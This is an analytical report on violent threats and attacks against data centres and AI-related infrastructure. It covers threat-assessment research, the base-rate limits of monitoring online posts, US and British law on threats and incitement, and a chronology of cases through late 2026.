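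### Countries that are not at war

The Gulf was still a war zone on 18 November, when Gulf states reported intercepting missiles and drones from Iran and its Houthi allies, according to Daily Maverick's *Iran attacks US bases in Gulf countries despite diplomatic efforts* (2026). Most of the world's more than 12,000 data centres, which are spread across 179 countries, are nowhere near such a conflict, and the known attacks are concentrated in a few places. For a site in Indiana, the risk of a missile strike depends almost entirely on whether the United States enters a war with a country able and willing to attack US territory.

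Police1's *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*, an article for US police officers, draws roughly this conclusion. Its author thinks the strikes on Yandex show why physical security matters, but stresses that circumstances in the United States are very different. He also discusses Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers that US agencies believe has entered infrastructure networks so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. He points out that this is not evidence that any particular American data centre faces a physical attack.

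States can also attack covertly in peacetime, and in Europe they have recruited criminals to do it. In March 2024 a group of men set fire to a London warehouse that held aid and satellite equipment for Ukraine. People linked to Russia's Wagner Group had recruited the organiser, a small-time drug dealer named Dylan Earl, over the internet. In October 2025 a British court sentenced him to 17 years in prison. Recruiters like these can work from another country through a messaging app, and the intelligence service loses none of its own people if the police catch the arsonist.

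This method may already have been used against a data centre. In October 2026 someone tried to set fire to one in Vilnius, Lithuania, and the country's prime minister blamed Russia. The suspects were still at large when CEOBS published its account, so no court had tested the accusation. CEOBS thinks the attackers were more likely interested in equipment for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, than in the data centre itself.

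Governments can be too quick to see sabotage, particularly when they already distrust the country they suspect. War on the Rocks lists several undersea cables that ships cut in suspicious circumstances, including one between Latvia and Sweden in January 2025. Sweden seized a vessel after that break, but Swedish prosecutors soon released it, having concluded that bad weather and poor seamanship were the cause.

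The difference between powerful states and weak individuals shrinks when states hire arsonists. A government that wants to avoid a war cannot use most of its weapons, so it may have to rely on someone with no more skill than any other arsonist. Its advantages are money and the ability to recruit another person if the first one fails. A guard would have no way to tell a paid arsonist from an angry resident. People monitoring online posts would have a harder time finding the paid arsonist, who has no grievance to write about.

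## How analysts tell advocacy from planning

The first disagreement between these views is whether anyone can tell, before an attack, who is planning one and who is only talking. Monitors think a trained analyst can find useful signs in what people post. Civil-liberties lawyers reply that the signs are so vague that the police can see danger wherever they expect it. Psychologists and police officers have studied this problem for more than thirty years in a field called threat assessment, the structured judgement of whether a person or group is moving toward violence. Most of their research concerns assassins, school shooters and terrorists, so it applies only by analogy to people who might attack a data centre.

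### Making a threat and posing one

In 1992 the US Secret Service began a study of all 83 people known to have attacked, or come close to attacking, a prominent person in the United States since 1949. Their targets included presidents, judges, business executives and celebrities. Fein and Vossekuil (2000) report in *Protective Intelligence and Threat Assessment Investigations* that none of the 43 people who attacked had directly threatened the target beforehand. Fewer than one in ten of the 83 had made a direct threat to the target or to law enforcement. But about two-thirds had said or written something that suggested they were considering an attack, usually to relatives, friends or colleagues, or in a diary.

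Fein and Vossekuil distinguish between making a threat and posing one. People threaten officials for many reasons, such as to get attention, ask for help or express anger, and most of them never attack anyone. Someone who intends to attack has a good reason not to warn the target.

This finding supports only limited conclusions. Fein and Vossekuil acknowledge that a quick police response may have stopped some people who made direct threats. Those people would be missing from a study of attackers. The sample is also small. Even if 7% of all such attackers threatened their targets, a group of 43 could by chance include none who did. Because the researchers started with attackers, they could not measure what share of people who make threats go on to attack.

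Studies of less extreme behaviour have found a similar pattern. The National Academies' *Threatening Communications and Behavior* (2011) compares six studies of people who pursued public figures, and finds that those who had sent no threats were more likely to approach the public figure than those who had. Many of the people who approached may have wanted only to talk, not to attack.

Meloy and O'Toole (2011), in *The Concept of Leakage in Threat Assessment*, describe an "intimacy effect", in which a direct threat predicts violence better the closer the relationship between the person who makes it and the target. A data centre manager should therefore probably worry more about a threat from a dismissed electrician who blames her than about the same threat from a stranger.

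The Secret Service researchers found no profile of an assassin. The 83 people they studied were between 16 and 73 years old, almost half had been to college and few had been arrested for violence. Their behaviour beforehand was more alike. Most had chosen a target and made preparations, often over months. Many had considered several targets, and some settled on one because another seemed out of reach. This is better evidence than The Soufan Center's survey for Veilleux-Lepage's idea that attackers turn to easier targets, though it comes from attacks on people.

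### Warning behaviours and leakage

Meloy, Hoffmann and colleagues later tried to describe these preparations more systematically. *The role of warning behaviors in threat assessment* (2012) proposes eight "warning behaviours", defined as acts that are evidence of increasing or accelerating risk. The table defines each one and gives an invented example of harmless conduct that an analyst might mistake for it.

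| Warning behaviour | Meaning | Harmless conduct that may look similar |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway | Research, planning or preparation for an attack | A resident photographs a construction site for a planning hearing. |
| Fixation | A pathological preoccupation with a person or cause, while work and relationships suffer | An organiser spends every evening on a campaign. |
| Identification | Seeing oneself as a warrior, or as the successor of earlier attackers | A hunter posts pictures of his rifles. |
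| Novel aggression | A first act of violence, separate from the planned attack, that tests the ability to be violent | A man gets into his first bar fight. |
| Energy burst | More frequent or more varied activity connected with the target | A campaigner sends forty emails in the week of a council vote. |
| Leakage | Telling a third party about an intent to harm the target | A student jokes to a friend about blowing the place up. |
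| Last resort | Growing desperation that leaves violence as the only option | A farmer facing eviction says he has nothing left to lose. |
| Directly communicated threat | A threat to the target or the police before an attack | A caller loses his temper and says something he doesn't mean. |

Leakage matters most to anyone who monitors posts, because the third party told of the intent can be an online audience. Meloy and O'Toole collected figures from several earlier studies. In the Secret Service study, 63% of the 83 people had made threats about the target, usually to people they knew. In a sample of 30 adult mass murderers, 67% had leaked their intent. In 81% of 37 school shootings, at least one other person knew about the shooter's idea or plan.

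These studies had no comparison groups, which makes the percentages much less useful than they look. If 65% of attackers leak and only one in 1,000 other angry people says something similar, leakage is 650 times as common among attackers and is a very strong sign. If one in 20 says it, the ratio is only 13. Nobody has measured how often people who are angry about data centres say such things, but these remarks do not seem rare on social media.

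In *Warning Behaviors of Explicit Threateners*, Almond, Zamany and colleagues (2026) surveyed adults in the United States and Canada about a threat they had made between 2015 and 2020. They recruited participants through a website for paid online tasks and had 257 left after dropping 88 who gave inconsistent answers. Pathway behaviour, an energy burst and novel aggression were each associated with roughly triple the odds that the person had gone on to commit physical violence.

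Tripled odds may still be low. If one in 1,000 people who threaten a data centre would attack it, an energy burst would raise the chance to about three in 1,000. Almond and colleagues also found that participants who had not been violent showed a fair number of warning behaviours. Their method leaves out many of the worst attackers, who are in prison or dead, and relies on people reporting their own violence honestly. They also counted a stated wish to do damage as a threat, which would include many posts that analysts in this field would otherwise treat as advocacy.

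### How structured professional judgement works

An assessor can judge a case by instinct, but Meloy and O'Toole note that this method has performed poorly in research. An assessor using an actuarial tool adds up points and checks a table showing how often people with the same score were violent in the past. Terrorist attacks are too rare for such tables to be reliable.

Structured professional judgement combines a fixed list of indicators with the assessor's own judgement. The assessor gathers information from sources such as interviews, police records and relatives. For each indicator, which has a written definition, she decides whether there is enough evidence to mark it present or absent. There is no pass mark, so she considers how the indicators fit together in this case, decides what to do and reviews the decision when something changes. The list keeps her from forgetting an important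 question, and the definitions make it easier for a colleague to check her reasoning.

Meloy's Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol (TRAP-18) is the most studied tool of this kind for terrorism. It contains the eight warning behaviours and ten "distal characteristics", which usually appear earlier and develop more slowly. The distal characteristics include a personal grievance combined with moral outrage, an ideology that justifies violence, failure at work, and dependence on an online community.

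Guldimann and Meloy (2020), in *Assessing the threat of lone-actor terrorism*, compare the two lists with weather forecasts. If an assessor finds only distal characteristics, she should issue a "watch", which means checking the case regularly. A single warning behaviour calls for a "warning", which means managing the case actively, for example by interviewing the person and his family, reviewing records and making safety plans. They add that people with three of the distal characteristics (grievance and outrage, ideology, and changes in thinking and emotion) probably need active management even without a warning behaviour.

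This rule makes sense for someone the police already have a specific reason to worry about, but it would be a bad way to sort strangers on the internet. Someone who writes on Reddit that he is going to burn down a data centre has told third parties of an intent to do harm, so an analyst who read the definition of leakage literally could flag him and start interviewing his relatives. Many lawful opponents also have a grievance, feel moral outrage and belong to an active group chat. Guldimann and Meloy warn against using their short definitions without training.

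### What the validation studies found

A useful risk assessment tool has to be reliable, meaning that two assessors reach similar answers about the same person, and valid, meaning that those answers are related to violence. Brouillette-Alarie, Hassan and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research on both in *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism*. They searched for studies up to the end of 2021 and found 20, covering six tools and 1,106 people. Thirteen concerned the TRAP-18.

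Researchers usually agreed when they scored the same cases, but ordinary users may agree much less. In a study of 22 European terrorists, two experts using the TRAP-18 reached an average kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two researchers who scored 50 cases with the ERG22+, a British tool for extremist offenders, reached a kappa of 0.93. When 33 trained practitioners scored two cases with the same tool, kappa was 0.47 for one case and 0.59 for the other.

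The evidence on validity is more limited, as only four studies tested whether people with more TRAP-18 indicators were more likely to have committed extremist violence. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues expressed each result as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| People studied | Number | Correlation with violence |
|---|---|---|
| Islamist extremists | 80 | 0.64 |
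| US "sovereign citizens", who reject the government's authority | 58 | 0.65 |
| Homeless people with severe mental illness | 44 | 0.82 |
| North American attackers and other people of security concern | 56 | 0.21 |

The combined figure was 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.79. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues are suspicious of such a high figure, because well-established tools for predicting other crimes reach about 0.3 to 0.5. The highest single figure comes from a study in which only two of the 44 people had committed extremist violence.

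All the studies were also done after researchers knew what had happened to the people involved, and most relied on public sources such as news reports and court records. Reporters investigate a terrorist's past much more thoroughly than the past of someone who never became violent, so they find more warning signs. In one study of 77 people, the coders could not score about half of the 18 indicators from public information. No study in the review scored people first and then waited to see who became violent, which is the test that matters for prediction.

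The weakest result, 0.21, deserves the most attention because it comes from a comparison close to the one police face. The study compared 33 attackers with 23 people whom the authorities had found worrying enough to intervene. Warning behaviours such as "pathway" and "last resort" were more common among the attackers, but the overall score separated the two groups poorly. However, some of the 23 might have gone on to attack if the authorities had not intervened. If so, the study counted correct warnings as mistakes, and 0.21 may understate how well the tool works.

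Guldimann and Meloy call the results promising but acknowledge the small samples and the need for independent research, since developers who test their own tools tend to get better results. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues conclude that the tools are useful checklists but that nobody should base an important security decision on one alone. They also found no direct evidence of how many false alarms the tools would produce in everyday use, the figure critics of the police most need.

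### A meme, a threat and a quiet woman

The Counter Extremism Project proposes a shorter list for data centres. It wants analysts to look for a specific target, reconnaissance, capability and movement toward action, rather than opposition to AI. The factors are sensible, but the organisation does not explain how to weigh them, and nobody seems to have tested them. Three invented cases show how analysts might apply them.

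In the first case, a man posts a picture of a burning data centre with the caption "One down, twelve thousand to go." Forty thousand people like it. He names no site, and the post contains no evidence that he has visited one, could attack one or has taken any step towards doing so. It is advocacy, much like the posts about symbolic targets that The Soufan Center collected. The number of likes may interest someone who studies public anger, but it is not evidence of whether he is dangerous, and an analyst has no good reason to find out who he is.

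In the second, a man sends nine emails in six weeks to the operator of a campus in his county. Each email names the campus, and the last says he will burn it down before it opens. He clearly has a specific target. All the details in his emails could have come from the local paper, so there is no evidence of reconnaissance. His capability is unknown. The emails have become more frequent, which might be an energy burst, or he might be writing more often because nobody has answered him.

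The operator should pass the emails to the police, and the police should talk to him, because he may have committed a crime and because a conversation could answer most of the open questions. If they find a lonely man who has never been near the site and is embarrassed to see them, he is probably not dangerous, even though he made a threat. If they find that he recently lost his job and has begun to prepare an attack, they will need to act quickly.

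The third case is a woman who used to argue about AI online and has stopped posting. She has chosen one site, returned to it several times for no ordinary reason and started acquiring the means to damage it. She has told her brother that people will soon have to listen. All four factors are present, but a program that collects posts would show only a user who seems to have lost interest.

Even an attacker who does post may leave the police almost no time to react. The gunman who attacked a Pittsburgh synagogue in 2018, the subject of the TRAP-18 study *The Tree of Life Synagogue Attack*, announced his intention online only minutes before he began. Guldimann and Meloy summarise a study of 111 lone-actor terrorists that found pathway behaviour, such as planning and preparation, in 93% of those the police stopped but only 72% of those who carried out their attacks. The difference may arise because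 the police caught the people whose preparations were easiest to see.

A would-be attacker's relatives are often the people most likely to notice a plan, but they may not believe it. Meloy and O'Toole describe a Finnish student who told his half-sister in 2007 that maybe he should go to his school and start shooting. She thought he was joking. He killed ten people there the next year. Robert Kennedy's assassin told a garbage collector about his plan weeks in advance, and the collector did nothing. A campaign that tells families whom to call, and that a call won't automatically lead to an arrest, might therefore prevent more violence than another keyword search.

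The four factors also overlap, so it is easy to count the same evidence more than once. Choosing a site, watching it and acquiring the means to damage it could all count as pathway behaviour in the TRAP-18. An analyst with one ambiguous report of a woman near a fence might tick "specific target", "reconnaissance" and "movement toward action", and treat that report as three pieces of evidence.

### The base-rate problem

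Even a very good screening method will mostly flag harmless people if the base rate, the share of dangerous people among everyone screened, is very low. Suppose that 100,000 people write hostile posts about data centres, and that five of them will carry out an attack. A computer program that screens all the posts, catches 80% of the future attackers and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else would flag four future attackers and about 1,000 harmless people.

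The program flags four of the five attackers. It also flags 1% of the other 99,995 people, or about 1,000. An officer who receives the list therefore has about 1,004 names, and four of them, or 0.4%, are real. In general, if b is the base rate, s the share of attackers that the screen catches and f the share of harmless people it wrongly flags, the chance that a flagged person is a future attacker is

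P(attacker | flagged) = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))

A company selling this program could truthfully say it is right about 99% of people, even though a program that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.995%.

Suppose investigators then make a second check on the 1,004 people, and it keeps three of the four future attackers but only 2% of the false alarms. That leaves about 23 people. Three of them, or about one in eight, are future attackers, compared with one in 20,000 of the authors originally screened. But the two checks together have missed two of the five attackers.

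| | People remaining | Future attackers among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile authors | 100,000 | 5 | 0.005% |
| After the screen | about 1,004 | 4 | 0.4% |
| After the second check | about 23 | 3 | 13% |

The second check helps this much only if it uses new information. A second analyst who rereads the same posts will probably find the same sarcastic people alarming. She needs to find out what each person has done, such as whether he has visited a data centre or frightened his family. The police may first have to identify an anonymous poster, often through a legal demand to the platform, and the check would cover about 1,000 harmless people. At ten hours a person, it would take 10,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for six officers.

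The 1% error rate in this invented example is far lower than any that researchers have demonstrated. In the study of 58 sovereign citizens, the TRAP-18 total correctly classified 76% of people as violent or nonviolent. A screen with the same accuracy would flag about 24,000 harmless people among the 100,000 authors and catch roughly four attackers. This is not a fair test of the TRAP-18, because Meloy designed it for individual cases.

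The result also depends heavily on the number of future attackers, which nobody knows. If there were 50 instead of five, about 4% of the people flagged by the first screen would be real attackers, as would about 60% of those left after the second check. Someone who thinks that AI is creating a new motive for violence could therefore reasonably expect more from monitoring than someone who thinks the April 2026 attacks were isolated, even if they agreed about the program's error rates.

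But on any plausible numbers, mass monitoring is a poor basis for treating individuals as suspects. An agency that opened a file on everyone the first screen flagged would have about 250 files on harmless people for each one on a future attacker. It would also miss people like the quiet woman, who is not among the 100,000.

Follow-up is much more likely to find someone planning an attack when there is a specific reason for concern, such as threats sent to one site or a call to the police from the person's brother. These signs separate the person from people who only post memes, so investigators start with a few people rather than 100,000 and have time to ask about each of them. Even a 13% chance of an attack easily justifies a conversation and a call to the site's manager, but it doesn't come close to justifying an arrest, since 20 of the 23 people would be innocent.

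### Where US and British law draw the line

A court decides whether someone has already committed a crime, while a threat assessor tries to predict what that person will do next. US law has separate rules for encouraging violence and for threatening it.

The rule on encouragement comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had spoken at a rally about possible "revengeance" against the government. The Court held that a state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it. A post saying that people should burn data centres almost never meets this test, because its readers are scattered and no attack is about to happen. A man who shouts "Burn it now!" to an angry crowd at the gates might well meet it.

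The rule on threats began with *Watts v. United States* (1969). At a rally against the Vietnam War, an 18-year-old said that if the army ever made him carry a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was President Lyndon Johnson. The Supreme Court called this political hyperbole and not a true threat, which means a statement conveying a serious intent to commit unlawful violence. It cited the setting, the conditional wording and the audience's laughter. Similar facts would help defend someone who joked at a public meeting about taking a bulldozer to a data centre.

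Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer he had never met, and some of them frightened her badly. Colorado convicted him on the ground that a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must also show that the speaker was at least reckless, meaning that he consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take his words as threats of violence. They do not have to prove that he planned to carry out the threats.

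Federal law also forbids people to use the mail, the telephone or the internet to threaten to damage a building with fire or explosives. The man who sent nine emails about burning down the campus could therefore face serious criminal charges, even if he has no means of setting a fire.

British law criminalises more advocacy. Section 1 of the Terrorism Act 2006 makes it an offence to publish a statement that a reasonable person would probably understand as direct or indirect encouragement of terrorism, if the publisher intends to encourage terrorism or is reckless about doing so. Indirect encouragement includes glorifying an attack in a way that suggests the audience should copy it. Prosecutors do not need to show that violence was imminent or that anyone was encouraged. The maximum sentence is 15 years.

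The British definition of terrorism includes serious damage to property and serious disruption of an electronic system, if the aim is to influence the government or intimidate the public and to advance a political or ideological cause. Someone who praised the French data centre arson and urged others to copy it could therefore face prosecution in Britain for a post that would almost certainly be lawful in the United States. This gives the British police more power to act early, but it also makes expressing sympathy with a saboteur riskier for people who would never attack a data centre themselves.

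In either country, the legality of a post is a poor guide to the danger its author poses. The Finnish student had posted videos of himself at a shooting range. Police rightly interviewed him about them the day before he attacked his school, but let him keep his gun because he had a licence and had broken no law. By contrast, a drunk teenager who emails a bomb threat to a data centre on another continent has probably committed a crime and may frighten the staff who have to leave the building, but he has no means of carrying out the threat.

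Police can have a good reason to look at a lawful post without having grounds to keep a record of it. US federal rules for shared criminal-intelligence databases bar agencies from storing information about a person's political views unless it relates directly to criminal conduct and there is reasonable suspicion that the person is involved.

### Following up the people whom analysts flag

The dispute continues largely because nobody has published what happened to the people whom monitors and police flagged. An agency or a firm such as SITE could take every author it flagged in one year, remove the names and have independent researchers check, after one year and again after three, how many had prepared or committed violence. The researchers would need to do the same for a random sample of hostile authors whom nobody flagged. If the flagged authors were much more likely to prepare or commit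 violence, the monitors would have good evidence that their warnings work. If there was little difference, the critics would be right that the analysts were mostly collecting angry opinions.

Such a study would need to be large. In the invented example, only four of 1,004 flagged people were future attackers, so a follow-up of 100 people would probably find none, whether or not the screen worked. A follow-up of 1,000 that found no violence would be much more informative, because it would suggest a true rate below about 0.3%. Several agencies would probably have to combine their records.

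If the police intervene and no attack follows, nobody can know whether they prevented one or bothered a harmless person. Meloy (2012) calls this the paradox of this work. Researchers can partly get around it by recording what officers found when they first made contact. If 200 visits turned up three people who had begun to prepare an attack, the warnings had some value, whatever those three would have done later. An agency whose visits turned up no preparation could hardly claim to have prevented 200 attacks.

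The researchers should also check whether each real attacker had posted anything the screen would have caught. Otherwise they would count false alarms but not misses. Assessors should score the old files without knowing who became violent, since hindsight makes almost any angry message look like a warning.

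## Whether attacks have followed the threats

Nobody has tracked what people flagged by monitors go on to do, so the best evidence is the record of attacks and plots. We can check whether each attacker had made threats online, or start with the threats and count how many people carried them out. The attackers and suspects below have no known link to a government unless an alleged one is mentioned. Accusations against them are unproven unless a court has convicted them.

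### Plots and attacks before the AI boom

People attacked machines long before data centres existed. The Luddites, who broke textile machinery in England from 1811, often sent the owner a threatening letter first. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 with bombs between 1978 and 1995, and newspapers printed his manifesto against technology only after his last attack.

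Pool Re's *Media and communications* (2026), a threat assessment from a British reinsurer of terrorism losses, lists five cases at data centres and power sites. In the oldest, which the press reported in 2007, a cell linked to al-Qaeda allegedly planned to infiltrate Telehouse Europe, a London site, and perhaps blow it up. Pool Re says the exact nature of the plot remains unclear.

On 16 April 2013 several gunmen fired for about 20 minutes at the Metcalf electricity substation in San Jose, California, and disabled 17 transformers that carried power to Silicon Valley. The utility rerouted electricity and avoided a large blackout. The gunmen escaped and their motive is unknown, so they may have had no interest in computers.

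Seth Pendley's plot is much better documented because he pleaded guilty. In January 2021 a member of the public told the FBI about alarming posts on a militia forum. According to the criminal complaint, Pendley had written there about conducting a dangerous "experiment". Loudoun Now's *Texas Man Pleads Guilty in Ashburn Data Center Attack Plot* (2021) reports from the court filings that he told someone on the encrypted app Signal that he planned to blow up a technology company's data centre. He later sent this person a list of addresses and showed them a hand-drawn map of an Amazon site in Ashburn, Virginia. The person was an FBI source and introduced him to an undercover FBI employee posing as an explosives supplier. Agents arrested Pendley in April, after he had loaded what he thought were bombs into his car, and in October a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison.

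Pendley's complaint was that he believed the FBI and the CIA used the servers; it was not about AI. He hoped to provoke "the oligarchy" into a reaction that would turn Americans against the government. He also thought the attack could destroy about 70% of the internet. Loudoun Now suggests he got this figure from a slogan local officials had used for decades to promote the county's data centres.

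His case supports the view that online posts can serve as an early warning. But his posts were useful only because a reader reported them and investigators then found out what he was doing in private.

Pool Re's five cases do not establish its claim that terrorists have shown both the intent and the capability to attack data centres and related infrastructure. Metcalf was the only attack that took place, and nobody knows whether the gunmen were terrorists. Pendley had no explosives except the fake ones the FBI gave him. Brandon Russell, a right-wing extremist sentenced to 20 years in August 2025, had conspired to attack Maryland's power grid, and Pool Re does not say that he was interested in data centres.

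The remaining case concerns only a threat. In February 2025 the authorities charged Ethan Early, then 25, with an act of terrorism for allegedly threatening to burn down a data centre owned by Elon Musk's company xAI in Memphis, Tennessee. Pool Re calls his motive unclear. The alleged threat doesn't show that he could have carried it out.

### Power lines and a building site in Europe

In March 2024 the Vulkangruppe, a German anarchist network, cut the power to Tesla's car factory at Grünheide, near Berlin. Lubrano reports that production stopped for several days and that Tesla put the damage at several hundred million euros. According to Abrams, the saboteurs opposed Musk, whom they called a "techno-fascist". The factory isn't AI infrastructure, but the same network later used AI to justify a similar attack.

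The clearest example of a deliberate attack on an AI data centre is the arson at Meudon, France, in November 2025. The data-centre company Equinix was building what it called an Artificial Intelligence Campus there, with the dense power and cooling that AI training needs. The anarchists who started the fire explained their motives only afterwards, in a communiqué. Lubrano mentions no threat beforehand and gives no figure for the damage.

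Two months later someone attacked power cables in Berlin, and 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses lost electricity. The Vulkangruppe claimed the attack and said its targets included AI data centres, but Lubrano does not mention any data centre that stopped working. Data centres usually have their own generators, unlike most homes, so the residents probably suffered more than the AI companies did.

Other attacks on European power lines have had similar results. In 2022, anarchists in Grenoble targeted two companies that make semiconductors and microelectronic components, and cut power to thousands of people and hundreds of businesses. In 2025, a fire at power pylons near Berlin, aimed at the Adlershof technology park, left tens of thousands of households without electricity for days.

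### The April 2026 attacks

At about 12:45 a.m. on 6 April 2026, someone fired roughly 13 shots at the home of the Indianapolis councillor Ron Gibson and left a note under the doormat that read "NO DATA CENTERS". Broadband Breakfast's *Political Battle Over Data Centers Turns Violent in Indianapolis* (2026) reports that on 1 April local officials had voted 6–2 on a rezoning measure for a data centre. Gibson, who supported the project, and his son were unhurt. The authorities called the shooting an "isolated, targeted incident", according to Tom's Hardware's *Indianapolis politician's home shot at 13 times over data center dispute*. Gliha and Freeman found in September that police had still not arrested anyone.

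The note makes the motive fairly clear, but it is unknown whether the gunman had threatened Gibson first. Abrams writes that only one of Gibson's constituents turned to violence, which assumes that the gunman lived in the district.

Four days later someone threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, after he allegedly tried to force his way into OpenAI's headquarters. According to The Soufan Center, he said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. He has pleaded not guilty.

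Moreno-Gama had left more traces online than any other suspect in the recent cases. He had earlier called for attacks on technology executives, and he had also posted on the Discord server of the protest group Stop AI, according to Dawn's *Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures* (2026). Valerie Sizemore, one of the group's founders, says he asked there whether he could discuss violence against the founders of AI companies. The moderators told him they would ban him if he did, and he never came back.

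The moderators were right to refuse. They could not tell whether he was serious, and his question was not a plan. But once he left, they could no longer see what he posted. Moderators might reasonably tell the police when a user asks such a question, though they would probably report many harmless people for each dangerous one.

The authorities also linked data centres to an alleged plot against a mixed martial arts event at the White House in June, but the link is weak. The Miami Herald lists data centres among the grievances of the five people charged with conspiracy to commit murder. Abrams, describing the court papers, writes only that one suspect had been in contact with an anti-government group that had complained about data centres' water use, among other things. The investigation began when the mother of a 19-year-old suspect called the police.

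### An explosion in Mesa and an occupation in Amsterdam

On 21 June 2026 a 23-year-old man allegedly caused an explosion and fire at an electricity substation in Mesa, Arizona, and was badly burned. Fox 10 Phoenix's *Man accused of causing explosion at Mesa SRP substation* puts the damage at $148,000 and says the substation powers a nearby data centre. A grand jury indicted him in October on five felony counts, according to KJZZ's *AZ man faces 5 felony charges*. The charges include arson, burglary and misconduct involving weapons. Prosecutors announced the indictment on 24 November, and his trial is due to begin on 10 March 2027.

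Nobody has publicly established a motive. In June a detective said it was unknown, and the reports of the indictment don't give one. KJZZ's headline calls the site a "substation for data centers", but that doesn't establish that the man was targeting data centres. He could have wanted to damage the electricity company, cause a blackout or do something else.

The first reports of the Mesa substation incident did not mention a data centre or an explosive device. Fox 10 Phoenix's *Suspect electrocuted while tampering with Mesa utility substation, police say* described an injured intruder and said the utility had reported no outages. A researcher might have classified the case as a break-in in June and as an attack on AI infrastructure in November, even though the public had learned nothing more about why it happened.

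The Amsterdam case is hard to classify for a different reason. In November police arrested between 150 and 200 people at a Microsoft data centre construction site, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent*. The climate group Fossielvrij had planned a peaceful protest against fossil fuel use in data centres, but another group apparently joined in and broke through the fences. Police said that some protesters had entered "with violence" and alleged damage to the site. They also found suspected stolen items among protesters' belongings.

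In one place Tom's Hardware says the arrests were for trespass, and in another it says they were for "domestic violence". The second phrase is almost certainly a machine translation of *huisvredebreuk*, a Dutch word for trespass.

Wrecking an excavator so that builders can't use it the next morning is sabotage. Occupying a site can stop construction for a day, but if nothing is damaged it is trespass, not sabotage. Cutting a fence to get in is a further crime, but it isn't quite sabotage because the purpose is to get past the fence. Stealing a tool or painting a slogan on a wall isn't sabotage either.

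Tom's Hardware does not specify what the protesters damaged, so it's unclear whether anyone at the site committed sabotage. Even if a few did, most of those arrested may have only walked in.

### The record by date

In the table, "none reported" means only that the accounts cited here mention nothing. It does not mean that investigators searched and found nothing.

| Date | Place | Target | Stated motive | Damage | Online signs beforehand | Legal status |
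|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported 2007 | London | Telehouse site | Unclear; alleged al-Qaeda link | None | None reported | Allegation; no conviction for this plot reported |
| April 2013 | San Jose, California | Metcalf substation | Unknown | 17 transformers disabled | None reported | Gunmen not identified |
| January to April 2021 | Ashburn, Virginia | Amazon data centre | To provoke "the oligarchy" | None; FBI stopped the plot | Forum posts and private messages | Seth Pendley pleaded guilty; ten years |
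| March 2024 | Grünheide, Germany | Tesla factory's power supply | Opposition to Musk | Several hundred million euros, according to Tesla | None reported | Vulkangruppe claimed it; no conviction reported |
| February 2025 | Memphis, Tennessee | xAI data centre | Unclear | None | The alleged offence is itself a threat | Ethan Early charged |
| November 2025 | Meudon, France | Equinix AI campus under construction | Opposition to surveillance and war | Fire; cost not reported | None reported | Anarchist cell claimed it; no arrest reported |
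| January 2026 | Berlin | Power cables | Opposition to fossil fuels and AI's electricity use | 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses without power | None reported | Vulkangruppe claimed it; no arrest reported |
| 6 April 2026 | Indianapolis | Ron Gibson's home | "NO DATA CENTERS" | About 13 shots; nobody hurt | None reported | No arrest by late September |
| 10 April 2026 | San Francisco | Sam Altman's home, then OpenAI's headquarters | Fear of AI, according to a document police found | Altman unhurt | Discord activity and calls to attack executives | Daniel Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty |
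| 21 June 2026 | Mesa, Arizona | Substation that powers a data centre | None established | About $148,000 | None reported | Suspect indicted; trial due in March 2027 |
| November 2026 | Amsterdam | Microsoft construction site | Opposition to fossil fuels in data centres | Police allege damage and theft | Campaign group published its aims | 150 to 200 arrests |

The table leaves out the attempted arson in Vilnius because Lithuania's prime minister blamed Russia for it. It also leaves out the September 2025 fire in Kathmandu, which demonstrators started during protests against Nepal's government.

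### What the attackers had said online

Early is accused only of making a threat. In two of the other ten cases, those of Pendley and Moreno-Gama, the suspect had reportedly brought up violence online beforehand.

In two of the ten cases, a suspect is known to have discussed violence online beforehand. The true number could be higher, because nobody has publicly identified the attackers at Metcalf, Grünheide, Meudon, Berlin or Indianapolis, so researchers can't search their posts. Only three identified people allegedly planned or carried out an attack alone: Pendley, Moreno-Gama and the man accused in Mesa. These include both suspects who discussed violence online, and little is public about the third. Warnings are therefore known in 20% of all the cases, or for two-thirds of the identified lone suspects, but there are too few cases for either percentage to mean much.

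The accounts of the Pendley and Moreno-Gama cases do not mention a direct threat to Amazon or Altman beforehand. This fits the Secret Service's finding that assassins rarely warn their targets. An employee who read only the messages sent to the company might have seen nothing unusual.

Online threats are also a misleading guide to what attackers choose. The Soufan Center found that direct threats about data centres more often targeted infrastructure than people. In the table, five cases concern a data centre, four an electricity supply and two someone's home. But the only two data centres that people entered or set on fire were still under construction, and nobody in the table damaged a working AI data centre.

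Attacks on electricity supplies are hard to count because those supplies serve so many people. The Mesa substation powers a data centre, and the transformers at Metcalf carried power to a region full of computers, but we can't infer from either fact what the attacker wanted to hit. If we count only the power attacks in which the attackers mentioned AI data centres, Berlin is the only one.

The strongest example of attacks following online calls is a campaign against Tesla. In spring 2025 anarchist blogs circulated a call to burn Teslas, and people then attacked dealerships in Toulouse, Lyon, Rome, Berlin and Dresden. Lubrano thinks the call caused the attacks. He may be right about some of them, but some of the arsonists might have acted anyway, because many people were already angry with Musk over his work for the US government, and anarchists had attacked Tesla sites in 2023 and 2024.

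Even so, a monitor should take a call like this one much more seriously than a joke on Reddit, because it specified a company and a season and appeared in a community whose members had already committed arson. Rita Katz's argument for watching violent communities is strongest in cases like this. No comparable sequence has been reported for data centres.

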